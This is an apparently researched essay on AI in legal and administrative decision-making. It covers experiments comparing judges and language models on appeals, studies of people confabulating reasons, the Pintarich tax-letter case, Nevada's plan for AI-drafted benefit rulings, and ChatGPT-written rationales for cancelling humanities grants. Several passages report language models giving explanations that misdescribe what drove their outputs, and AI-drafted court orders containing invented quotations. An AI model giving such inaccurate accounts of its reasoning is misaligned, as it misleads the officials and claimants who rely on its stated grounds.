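Posner and Saran do not count GPT-4o's strictness as a success. They argue that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so a model that decides like a student probably lacks something that experience teaches, such as a sense of when following a precedent would be unjust. But judges can be better than students overall and still be worse in this respect. Spamann and Klöhn describe the influence of sympathy simply as bias, and *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants.

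The judges' silence is also awkward for Posner and Saran's view. A judge who believed that a defendant's good character justified a lenient reading of the law could have written that down, and the prosecution could then have answered it. The judges may have left it out because they did not think it was a good reason. If so, what Posner and Saran see as wisdom was not wisdom by the judges' own standards. Otherwise, the judges left it out because they thought the official account of how judges decide would not let them give it, and they were using a power that nobody could check.

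### Rules, standards and newer models

A second pair of experiments compared rules with open-ended standards. A rule specifies the fact that settles a question, while a standard requires the judge to assess the situation as a whole, which leaves more room for discretion. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. The rule, for judges assigned to Wyoming, was to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The standard, for judges assigned to South Dakota, was to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

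In only a little over half of their decisions, the judges chose the law that the researchers counted as correct. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered. The most striking result of the war-crimes experiment therefore did not recur in a more ordinary case with nearly twice as many judges.

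Posner and Saran ran this experiment on GPT-5 in a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The model chose the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, and sympathy had no significant effect.

| Who decided | Case | Did the law affect decisions? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 federal judges | War crimes | Not detectably | Yes |
| 91 law students | War crimes | Yes | No |
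| GPT-4o | War crimes | Yes | No |
| 61 federal judges | Car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| GPT-5 | Car accident | Yes, in every run | No |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but other models did not, according to sud.ua's *GPT-5 здобув перемогу над суддями-людьми у юридичному протистоянні*, a Ukrainian report on the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%. These are all language models, so strict adherence to the law can't simply result from being one. Posner and Saran's summary of the earlier study, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, had nevertheless called it "deeply embedded" in the architecture. A model could score 50% without guessing if it always applied the law of the place of the accident, because it would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one.

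GPT-5's perfect score under the standard is the result most relevant to discretion, but it is hard to interpret. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion it gives her rather than making a mistake. GPT-5 would score 100% if South Dakota's standard had a right answer in this case, like the order to choose the most experienced soldiers, and the model found it. It would also score 100% if the standard left the choice open and the model treated it as settled, which McCann would call fettering. To tell which happened, researchers would have to add facts that ought to matter under the standard but not under the rule, such as a long business relationship centred on the state where the accident happened, and see whether the model's answers shifted only in South Dakota.

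Klerman and Spamann acknowledge another weakness in the design. The rule always pointed to the law of the place of the accident and the standard always pointed to the law of the parties' home state, so a judge who simply prefers one of those laws will look more obedient under one test than under the other. GPT-5's training data may also have included the 2022 paper. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro is now its developer's latest model.

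Models look less like formalists when they aren't acting as appeal judges. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models act as jurors with assigned backgrounds in controversial criminal cases, and found that ideology and affinity with the defendant drove their decisions. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. The contrast with GPT-4o's behaviour on appeal suggests that its indifference to sympathy comes at least partly from the role in its instructions. Stories and transcripts describe jurors as open to a defendant's emotional appeal, which judges are officially supposed to resist.

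Models are also consistent where the law gives no answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. But one model's consistency may hide disagreement between models. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five systems whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if the other side would receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Scholars of contract law have argued over this question for generations, so GPT-5 can't have been following a settled rule. Someone who consulted it would get a definite answer, presumably with good arguments, and might never learn that Claude Opus 4.1 leans strongly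 the other way.

### Stockings and photographs

Two much-cited psychological studies suggest that ordinary people are often bad at reporting what influenced their decisions. Judges may be better or worse at this because they work under unusual constraints.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, so the shoppers were picking one without a reason to prefer it. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Yet most explained their choice by pointing to something about the stockings, such as the knit, and none mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected them, nearly all of them denied it.

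Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions much as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly have influenced someone. The same year, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by varying facts in a job applicant's file, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Readers of the file rated her and reported how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such facts would affect a reader. The readers' reports closely matched the guesses, and both were mostly wrong about what had shifted the ratings, except for ratings of her intelligence. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with another model's and found the replacements nearly as useful.

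Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such experiments ask people about a difference between groups that none of them saw. A reader might be right that the coffee didn't affect her, even if it affected readers on average. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers in the stockings experiment may have examined the pairs from left to right and compared each with the one before. Position would then have influenced them only through the order of inspection, and a shopper who said that the last pair felt a little finer could have been correctly reporting the reason for her choice, even though the pairs didn't actually differ. People answer other questions more accurately, such as how much weight they generally give to each attribute of an option.

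The Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than about 26% including those they claimed afterwards to have suspected. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down. Some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for real choices.

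The experimenter's question limits what the result shows. A person holding a photograph who is asked "why did you choose her?" may just describe what she likes about the face, and the answer had little consequence. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 but first helped some participants recall in detail how they had made the choice. Those participants detected about 80% of the switches, against roughly a third for the rest, so people may have better access to their reasons than they normally use. The original experiment shows only that sounding sincere and specific is no evidence that an explanation is true, not that the explanations of the real choices were false.

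A later experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, in 2014, is more relevant to the comparison with machines. If participants rejected a face but then accepted it as their choice after a switch, they became more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Their explanation of the first choice was false, but it seems to have helped shape the second choice.

### The dispute over a double standard

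Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan drew on evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that regulators overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, which could make regulation stricter than is necessary or useful. They conclude, as Zerilli does in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are enough for machines because such explanations are enough for people.

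In their reply, *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that we should require more transparency of algorithms than of people in two kinds of situation. They apply the argument to self-driving vehicles, among other things. After a fatal crash, an explanation of the car's goals would satisfy few people if its designers need to know which component failed before they can prevent another crash.

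Legal decisions give further reasons to ask more of an AI model than of a human judge. One judge's soft spot for a certain kind of defendant affects only the cases in her courtroom, and other judges have different soft spots. If every court in a country used the same model, a bias in it would affect every defendant, and no second judge would be there to disagree. People also have long experience of how human judges go wrong, so a lawyer knows to worry about a tired or vindictive judge but could not guess that a model's decision depended on which brief came first. A model can also be made more transparent, because it is easy to have it decide the same appeal a thousand times with a different defendant and no memory of its earlier decisions, which is impossible with a judge.

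Zerilli and colleagues are most persuasive when they say that people can do without explanations of mechanism. But their argument is no reason to forgo tests of whether a stated reason affected the decision. If the reasons humans state are unreliable in this way, that favours testing both judges and AI models, and only practical difficulty stops us from testing judges more often.

### Accuracy and answerability

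Defenders of AI decision-making sometimes argue that a machine's reasons are no worse than people's, because people rationalise too. The evidence on accuracy gives this some support. The judges in the war-crimes experiment wrote opinions about precedent even though the defendant's character had influenced their decisions. GPT-4o also wrote about precedent, which had in fact influenced its decisions. Experiments with hints and edited files found that models' explanations are often incomplete or wrong, but studies of people have found much the same.

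But a judge's opinion commits her to the reasons it gives, as well as reporting how she reached her decision. Suppose she overturns a sympathetic defendant's conviction because she feels sorry for him, but writes that the trial court required too little proof of intent. The next month an unsympathetic defendant appeals on the same point, and his lawyer quotes her opinion. She must now overturn his conviction too, find a relevant difference, or admit that she was wrong. The second defendant benefits from the reason she gave if she stands by it, even though it wasn't what moved her in the first case.

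The same experiments raise a serious objection to this. If precedent had no detectable effect on one group of judges and only a doubtful effect on another, judges may not be bound by reasons at all, their own or anyone else's. The objection has some force, and no one should assume that a published reason will control the next case. But the judges in both experiments decided alone, in under an hour, in a case with no consequences, and nobody would appeal, dissent from or quote their decisions. A judge is bound by her reasons in large part because other people can hold her to them, and the experiments left those people out.

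A model might even be easier than a judge to bind to its past reasons. GPT-4o followed precedent closely, so a court could probably make it more consistent than many judges are by adding each of its opinions to the file for the next case. As with the scholarship fund, though, the court would be doing the binding. It would choose which opinions to include, and if it left out an embarrassing one, the model would not object that it had decided differently before. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions a common assumption that an AI system could replace a judge if it produced the same outcomes with the same justifications. Such a replacement would lose, among other things, a judge's objection to being made to contradict herself.

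In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) gives a different reason for preferring the judge. He argues that even if an AI system correctly predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This is a version of Sandis's and Graff's objection to saying that SmartCredit has reasons, and a defender could give the same reply. The argument from answerability doesn't depend on who is right, because it would apply even to a system that undoubtedly had reasons, if nobody could hold the system to them.

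It applies most clearly when the legal considerations are evenly balanced. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents an argument that judgment can't be reduced to computation in some cases, including those where the facts are settled but the legal standard doesn't determine whether they meet it. A judge has no special method for such cases either. In his lecture, Posner accepted that a close call may be little better than a coin toss, and said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can argue about a model's decision too, but only with each other or with whoever chose to rely on it. That person can answer for the decision only by taking responsibility for its grounds, and some legal systems therefore require the authorised official to apply her own mind to the material.

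## A tax letter nobody had considered, and rulings drafted by a model

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about whether a tax official had made a decision by sending a letter he hadn't read. The official had typed details into a template that combined them with standard paragraphs, and no AI was involved. The letter still looked like a considered decision, though nobody had considered it. The same can happen when an official signs a language model's draft without reading it.

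### The letter

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent him a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel all the interest. The law allowed this on several grounds, the broadest being that it was "otherwise appropriate", so whoever handled the request had wide discretion.

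The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. In early December, he spoke by phone to Pintarich, who described a long divorce and years in which a trustee had controlled his assets. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the ATO wanted the tax in full while it considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

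Celantano typed some details into one of the ATO's hundreds of template letters, and the system generated the letter and sent it from another office. He did not read it before it went out. It contained an agreement to "accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax and almost $318,000 less than the total on the statement. Celantano later testified that the sentence about interest shouldn't have been there and that he couldn't explain how it got in. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money, and he paid on the due date.

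The ATO still wanted the rest of the interest. In 2015 it refused most of Pintarich's request to cancel the interest, then in May 2016 it cancelled part of it, partly because the ATO's own letter had led him to borrow. Pintarich asked the Federal Court to set the 2016 decision aside, arguing that the ATO had already cancelled nearly all the interest in December 2014 and had no power to decide the same request twice.

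### A mental process and an outward act

The trial judge ruled against Pintarich, and he appealed. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the letter's natural meaning was that paying $839,115.43 would clear the whole debt. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still dismissed the appeal because they thought the ATO had not made the decision the letter seemed to announce.

They held that a decision to cancel interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act to express it. The letter could serve as the outward act, but nobody had reached the conclusion. Celantano believed that he could cancel no more than $75,000, because an internal policy set that limit for officers at his level. His legal authority had no limit, but his belief explains why he left the question for later. Nobody else at the ATO had considered it either.

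The majority accepted that Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay. His notes gave reasons, quoting ATO guidance that told officers to look at matters such as the taxpayer's finances and how he came to be unable to pay. The letter therefore expressed one decision with recorded reasons and what looked like another, about the interest, with none. Pintarich's divorce might have justified cancelling the interest, but no official had acted on that reason. The sentence about interest had only causes, such as Celantano's typing and the wording of the template.

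Moshinsky and Derrington admitted that the result might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, but said that the circumstances were unusual and that an agency would normally need evidence that a letter didn't reflect a real conclusion. But here the evidence came from the ATO's own officer and his notes. An agency that finds it has sent an unread letter can choose to produce such evidence only when the mistake was expensive. On the majority's reasoning, an unread refusal is not a decision either, but the applicant would rarely discover that nobody had considered his application.

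Pintarich might have done better by arguing that the letter formed a contract, or that the ATO could not go back on a statement he had relied on. His lawyers raised these arguments only after the appeal judges asked about them, and the court refused to consider them so late. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) reports that Australia's High Court then declined to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

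### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr, the third judge, would have allowed the appeal. He agreed that people usually reach a conclusion before they announce a decision, but he did not think this was always necessary. The majority had taken their two elements from a refugee case about whether a tribunal member could reconsider a decision after signing it. Nobody in that case doubted that the member had reached a conclusion, so the judges had no reason to ask whether a decision could exist without one.

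Kerr cited a case in which two organisers had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. A court held that when the local council approved one application, it also refused the other, even if nobody had considered refusing it. Similarly, if the scholarship trustees give their only award to Ahmed, they have decided against Brown even if they never opened her file. The majority thought the polo case was different from Pintarich's because approving one application necessarily meant rejecting the other, whereas giving Pintarich time to pay did not necessarily cancel his interest.

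A decision can also differ from what the decider meant. Courts can correct accidental errors in their orders under the "slip rule", but an order with such an error is still an order. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text, and signs and sends it without checking. He thought the ATO could not have disowned that letter, and that using a template made no difference.

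Instead of the majority's elements, Kerr proposed asking whether the official acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test. Celantano's letter passed because the ATO had given him the request, he had authority to grant it, he had discussed it with Pintarich, and he had meant to send a letter about the outcome.

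Much of the dissent is about fairness to the recipient. If officials could cancel a decision by testifying that they had been thinking something else, nobody could safely act on an official letter. Pintarich had no warning that anything was wrong, and he had asked for the letter so that he could borrow against it. Kerr noted that the bank might have lent money it otherwise wouldn't have, though he did not base his conclusion on this. He also found it artificial for the ATO to stand by the letter's payment date while ignoring its sentence about interest.

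Finally, Kerr thought that automation was making the majority's idea of a decision outdated. Government departments already relied on software for decisions in bulk, and people became involved only when someone asked for a review. He wrote that complex decisions without human thought were "rapidly becoming unexceptional", and that the legal idea of a decision had to take account of this. He therefore doubted the majority's prediction that similar cases would be rare. Huggins agrees with him, citing a journalist who in 2017 counted 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions.

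The argument from fairness seems stronger than the argument from automation, since the template garbled a letter about something Celantano had decided, as a careless typist might have done, and did not decide anything in his place. But if Kerr was right, a public body can make a decision for which nobody has an operative reason. The ATO would have given up almost $318,000 without anyone there thinking that it should. If asked for its reasons, the ATO could have listed considerations that favoured cancelling the interest, but it could not truthfully have said that it acted on them.

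A language model would have made the mistake harder to spot. If it had been given the accountant's request and asked for a letter, it might have written that the ATO was cancelling the interest because the divorce had kept Pintarich from his records. The law recognises that kind of ground, and any reader would assume that an officer had considered it. On the majority's view, there would still be no decision if no officer had done so.

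### Statutes that make a computer's output a decision

Parliament can remove doubt about whether a decision was made. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as a government agency's. Lawyers call this a deeming provision because it requires something to be treated as true whether or not it is. If a similar provision had authorised a program to decide requests to cancel interest, a court would not have had to ask whether an officer had reached a conclusion about Pintarich.

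A deeming provision also settles which public body is legally responsible for the decision, but it does not supply a reason. This hardly matters when the decision follows a simple rule. If a program rejects a proposed business name because another company has already registered it, the rule and the match explain the rejection, and the people who made the rule can say why they wanted it. With a discretionary decision, the agency becomes responsible for a choice even though nobody there may have examined the grounds for it. If a statute had deemed SmartCredit's label to be a loan officer's judgement, Lucie would have known whom to complain about but not what had counted against her.

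Australia is now extending automation to decisions of this kind. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with disabilities. The Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate committee that a bill to reform the scheme would let its chief executive automate a broad range of administrative action. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum covered exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The law can treat a chief executive as satisfied that someone doesn't need a wheelchair, but if no person actually was, there is no one to ask why. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS (2026).

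New Zealand passed a law in May 2026 that allows more automation in its welfare system. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the government promised to use this automation only for straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion", a limit similar to the one in German law.

Australia has not yet adopted general rules on automated decisions. iTnews reports that the federal government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for its agencies. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a site that tracks Parliament, the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, and require them to explain automated decisions to the people affected.

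A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make, according to Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More*. Applicants will learn from these policies that software was involved in decisions like theirs, but not why their own applications failed. Even this would be an improvement. When Australia's information regulator checked 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

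In Australia's aged-care system, human assessors visit older people and record their needs, and a tool then sets the level of funding. In many cases, people whose health had got worse asked for a reassessment and received a lower level than before, and the assessors could see the result but not override it. This differs from *Pintarich*, where Celantano had the power to change the outcome but didn't look at it. In neither case does the official's contact with the applicant give the decision a human reason. The Senate has passed a bill to allow overrides, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it.

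### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Unlike a template, a language model can generate arguments for a result, and US officials have already used ChatGPT to write rationales for cancelling humanities grants. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use Vertex AI Studio, a Google cloud service, in appeals over unemployment benefits. According to the press reports he quotes, the tool would read the hearing transcript and documents, analyse the claim, and recommend approving, denying or modifying it. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if she agreed, sign and issue it as her decision. The department expected each ruling to take five minutes instead of three hours. Pasquale was still describing this as a plan in November 2025.

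Whether five minutes is enough depends on what the referee already knows. A half-hour hearing at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of about 4,500 words, which takes 18 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who wasn't at the hearing couldn't read even the transcript in five minutes. A referee who conducted the hearing that morning might only need to check that the draft matches what she heard.

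The procedure also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A referee who agrees just signs the document, but if she disagrees, she has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could help the department improve the tool, but a busy referee with mild doubts may prefer to avoid one.

Experts quoted in the press warned that mistakes could be hard to undo, because a court reviewing one of these rulings can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Pasquale thinks the concern is mainly about disputed facts and the credibility of witnesses, on which American courts often defer to whoever heard the evidence. That deference makes sense if the referee weighed the testimony, but if she signed a draft that misread the transcript, the court would be deferring to an assessment that nobody had made. As a warning, Pasquale cites recent orders that staff of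 two federal judges drafted with generative AI, which misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

### Reasons without a reasoner

Pasquale accepts some automation. If a camera films a car running a red light, a short description is enough to explain the fine, and a computer can issue a fishing licence as long as a refused applicant can soon reach a person. He argues that in most other cases a responsible human should work out the reasons in response to what the applicant has said.

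Supporters of Nevada's plan might compare the tool to a law clerk, who drafts opinions that a judge then signs. Pasquale thinks this comparison fails because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, while a language model only predicts the next token and can't appreciate what losing benefits would mean to someone. This argument is open to the same dispute as Sandis's and Graff's conditions for acting on a reason. It also doesn't show that a clerk's draft is acceptable, since a referee who signs it without reading doesn't gain her understanding of the claimant's hardship.

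His more persuasive argument is that the comparison with a clerk is irrelevant where the law requires the decision-maker to do the thinking. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), First Nations women considered land near a proposed development sacred, but did not want to disclose publicly why. A statute required the responsible minister to consider representations about the site, but he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that a minister may get help finding out what the material contains, but must evaluate it himself. Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations, and that he must know what they say and "appreciate who is making them". Lawyers now call this the duty of *active consideration*.

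The duty applies whether a trusted adviser or a language model wrote the summary, so Pasquale can rely on it without proving anything about what models understand. But the duty depends on what the statute requires and of whom. In *Tickner*, the statute required the minister to form a view personally. Finding a better summariser would not have relieved him of that duty, though Parliament could have given the task to someone else.

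Pasquale also accepts that reading everything may be impossible. In another Australian case about the duty, *Carrascalao*, the minister had more than 700 pages of submissions. Pasquale would let a minister skip some of this, but not the core arguments and any supporting points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases even for that, he says, the country needs more ministers, or Parliament should share the duty more widely. But somebody has to identify the core arguments before the minister reads them. If a model does this, it may leave out the argument that would have changed the minister's mind, and the minister would have no way of noticing.

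A claimant in Nevada may not be able to use this doctrine. Pasquale explains that American law emphasizes explanation instead, requiring a federal agency to "articulate" a satisfactory connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. He thinks the word suggests thought and not merely the production of reasons. This is a lot to infer from one verb. A court applying the standard can read the explanation but can't observe the thinking, and a language model is good at producing explanations that connect facts to choices.

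Even where the duty applies, active consideration gives an official a chance to have reasons of her own but doesn't ensure that she will identify them correctly. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment read the briefs and wrote their own opinions, but didn't mention the defendant's character, which had influenced them.

### A qualified defence of the rubber stamp

The legal scholar Adam Samaha has argued that rubber-stamping, or approving something with little or no independent thought, isn't always due to laziness or self-interest. In "Rubber Stamps", which Pasquale quotes, Samaha suggests that it can be a way "to achieve decision quality at tolerable cost", or a second-best response to overwork or legal constraints.

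Suppose an appeals office has 1,000 appeals and 400 hours of referees' time. If the referees spend three hours on each appeal, they can decide 133, and the other claimants have to wait. But if 900 of the appeals are straightforward and 100 are difficult, the referees could spend five minutes on each straightforward appeal and three hours on each difficult one. They would then decide them all in 375 hours. Claimants who need the money for rent might reasonably prefer this, provided someone can reliably tell which appeals are difficult.

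This is a good argument for quick approvals, but it doesn't make the paragraphs in the 900 rulings the referees' reasons. The office's reason for its policy is that claimants need prompt answers and most drafts are right. The office could tell a claimant that software drafted her ruling and a referee checked it briefly. That would be more honest than issuing a page of analysis over the referee's signature, and it would warn her and any court not to assume that the referee had weighed the evidence.

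Samaha also considered "thoughtfulness audits" to catch officials who approve things without thinking. He doubted they would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and even harder to verify, and even random audits cost money. He added that the people who could impose such audits do not always want them.

### Judging the text by the human standard

Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) take nearly the opposite view to Pasquale's. In *What's in the Box?*, a study based on Danish law, they argue that an agency using software should meet the standard the law already applies to human officials, and no higher one. Their example is a Danish law that compensates parents for earnings they lose while caring for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". If the authority refuses a parent because the child's illness isn't serious enough, it has to refer to the illness and explain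 why that illness falls outside the legal category. The parent can then dispute the diagnosis or the authority's reading of the law.

Olsen and colleagues, like Zerilli, see no more need to describe the software's calculations than to describe what went on in a caseworker's brain. The parent needs a legal explanation, which connects the decision to the law and the facts. An accurate account of the process behind the decision might not show whether the refusal was lawful. Holding every draft to the same standard, whether a person or software wrote it, also leaves the authority fully responsible for the decision.

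This argument is convincing about justification, since a parent with a clear and correct legal explanation can appeal without knowing who drafted it. But the drafting can still matter, because Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful about the grounds that support the decision. When people make the decisions, that has usually depended on somebody in the office knowing what those grounds were. A caseworker who drafts a refusal has at least read the file. If software writes the draft and a manager signs it unread, the text can look the same even though nobody knows whether the stated grounds are the ones the authority would rely on.

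Olsen and colleagues propose an *administrative Turing test* to check that software meets the human standard. It is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine shows it can think if a judge can't tell it from a person by exchanging typed messages. In the administrative version, a caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing which is which, and bases the final decision on the one that is more convincing and explains the matter better to the citizen. The final decision is then added to the program's training data. The authority may use the program only if its drafts are not immediately distinguishable from human ones.

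Today's language models would probably pass this test easily, because they are trained on the kind of text officials write. Passing would show that a draft reads like a caseworker's, but not that the stated grounds affected the program's recommendation. In a discretionary case, there could be good arguments for either result, so the more convincing draft may just be the better written one.

The blind comparison is still a good idea for another reason. A referee in Nevada would know that the single recommendation in front of her came from the software, and she might defer to it because it seems objective or distrust it because it comes from a machine. An official with two unlabelled drafts can't judge either one on those grounds. If the drafts reach different results, she also has to decide between them, much as a trustee would if shown the model's paragraphs for Ahmed and Brown side by side.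 If they reach the same result, she may still approve it without much thought.

The obvious drawback is that a person has to write a draft for every case, so Nevada would save no time. It could run the comparison on a random sample instead. If a person also spent three hours drafting a ruling for one appeal in 20, the average time would rise from 5 minutes to 14, which is still much less than three hours. The other 19 appeals would lack the protection of a second draft, but the department would learn how often its referees reject the software's draft when they don't know where it came from.

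### Making a drafted reason one's own

Suppose a Nevada claimant, Evans, left a warehouse job because he thought the forklifts were unsafe. The software drafts a refusal that cites his failure to tell his employer about the danger. The referee reads the draft, checks the transcript and confirms that he didn't complain. She thinks this matters because the employer could have repaired the forklifts, and she signs. The failure to complain is now her reason for refusing him, even though she didn't write the sentence or think of the point herself. People often act on reasons that others suggest to them.

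The failure to complain is the referee's reason even if the paragraph was a rationalisation of the software's recommendation. Perhaps the model recommended refusal because the employer's documents came first in the file, and the failure to complain had no effect on it. The draft would then misdescribe how the model reached its recommendation but correctly explain why the referee refused Evans. She considered the reason before she decided, so it is not post hoc in relation to her decision.

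The model still influences the ruling when the referee adopts its reason as her own. If the employee's documents had come first, the model might have recommended paying Evans because nobody should have to work near dangerous machinery, and the referee might have found that convincing too. The order of the documents would then have determined which good reason she adopted, without her knowing.

The department could measure this with a version of the counterfactual test. It could take closed appeals, prepare a draft ruling for each side, and give each referee one of the two at random. If nearly all the referees signed whichever draft they received, their signatures would be poor evidence that they had evaluated the grounds. If they usually rejected drafts that relied on bad evidence or weak arguments, the department would have reason to trust their signatures on the other drafts. Disagreement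 over evenly balanced appeals would be less worrying, since two careful referees can decide such cases differently.

The referee can't responsibly adopt a claim of fact just by reading the draft. If Evans did complain and the software missed it, the referee can find out only from the transcript or her memory of the hearing. She also has to understand why the fact counts against him, well enough to answer if he asked what difference a complaint would have made. And she must be free to reach a different result. An aged-care assessor may have good grounds for agreeing with the tool's classification, but her agreement isn't why the applicant gets that level of funding.

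She may also agree with the result but not the reason. Suppose she decided during the hearing that Evans was lying about the forklifts. If she signs the draft because it refuses him, his failure to complain is only a stated reason, and he will spend his appeal arguing against a reason that didn't decide his case. She ought to replace the paragraph with her real ground. Similarly, if a draft gives three grounds and she has considered only one, her signature appears to cover all three although she has adopted only one. She should delete the other two or consider them before signing.

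The law can still hold her to whatever she signs. On Kerr's approach, an official who sends a letter without checking it can't disown its contents later, and a referee could likewise have to answer for a ground she never read. That protects people who rely on her ruling. It can also make adoption more likely, because a referee who expects another claimant to quote her ruling to her has a motive to read it first. But she can be answerable for a reason she didn't act on, so a court that wants to know whether she considered Evans's evidence needs more than her signature.

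In *Pintarich*, the best evidence came from notes that Celantano made before the letter existed. They showed that he had thought about the payment date and had put off thinking about the interest. Nevada could get similar evidence by asking each referee to write down her provisional result and main ground before opening the draft. This would take a minute or two if she had conducted the hearing. If she changed her mind after reading the draft, she could add what persuaded her.

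## ChatGPT's rationales for cancelling US humanities grants

In April 2025, US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Their records show that they had already listed most of the grants as money to recover when one of them asked ChatGPT how individual projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. She set out the evidence in enough detail to show what ChatGPT's one-line explanations contributed.

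### From staff ratings to "DEI rationales"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. Expert reviewers, agency staff and an advisory council normally consider an application before the chair decides whether to fund it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about 20 years, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and the examples he gave involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

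In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end their funding of DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the President's executive office that looked for spending to cut. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, the acting chair, a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed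 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, which Cavanaugh thought the government could "presumably" claw back.

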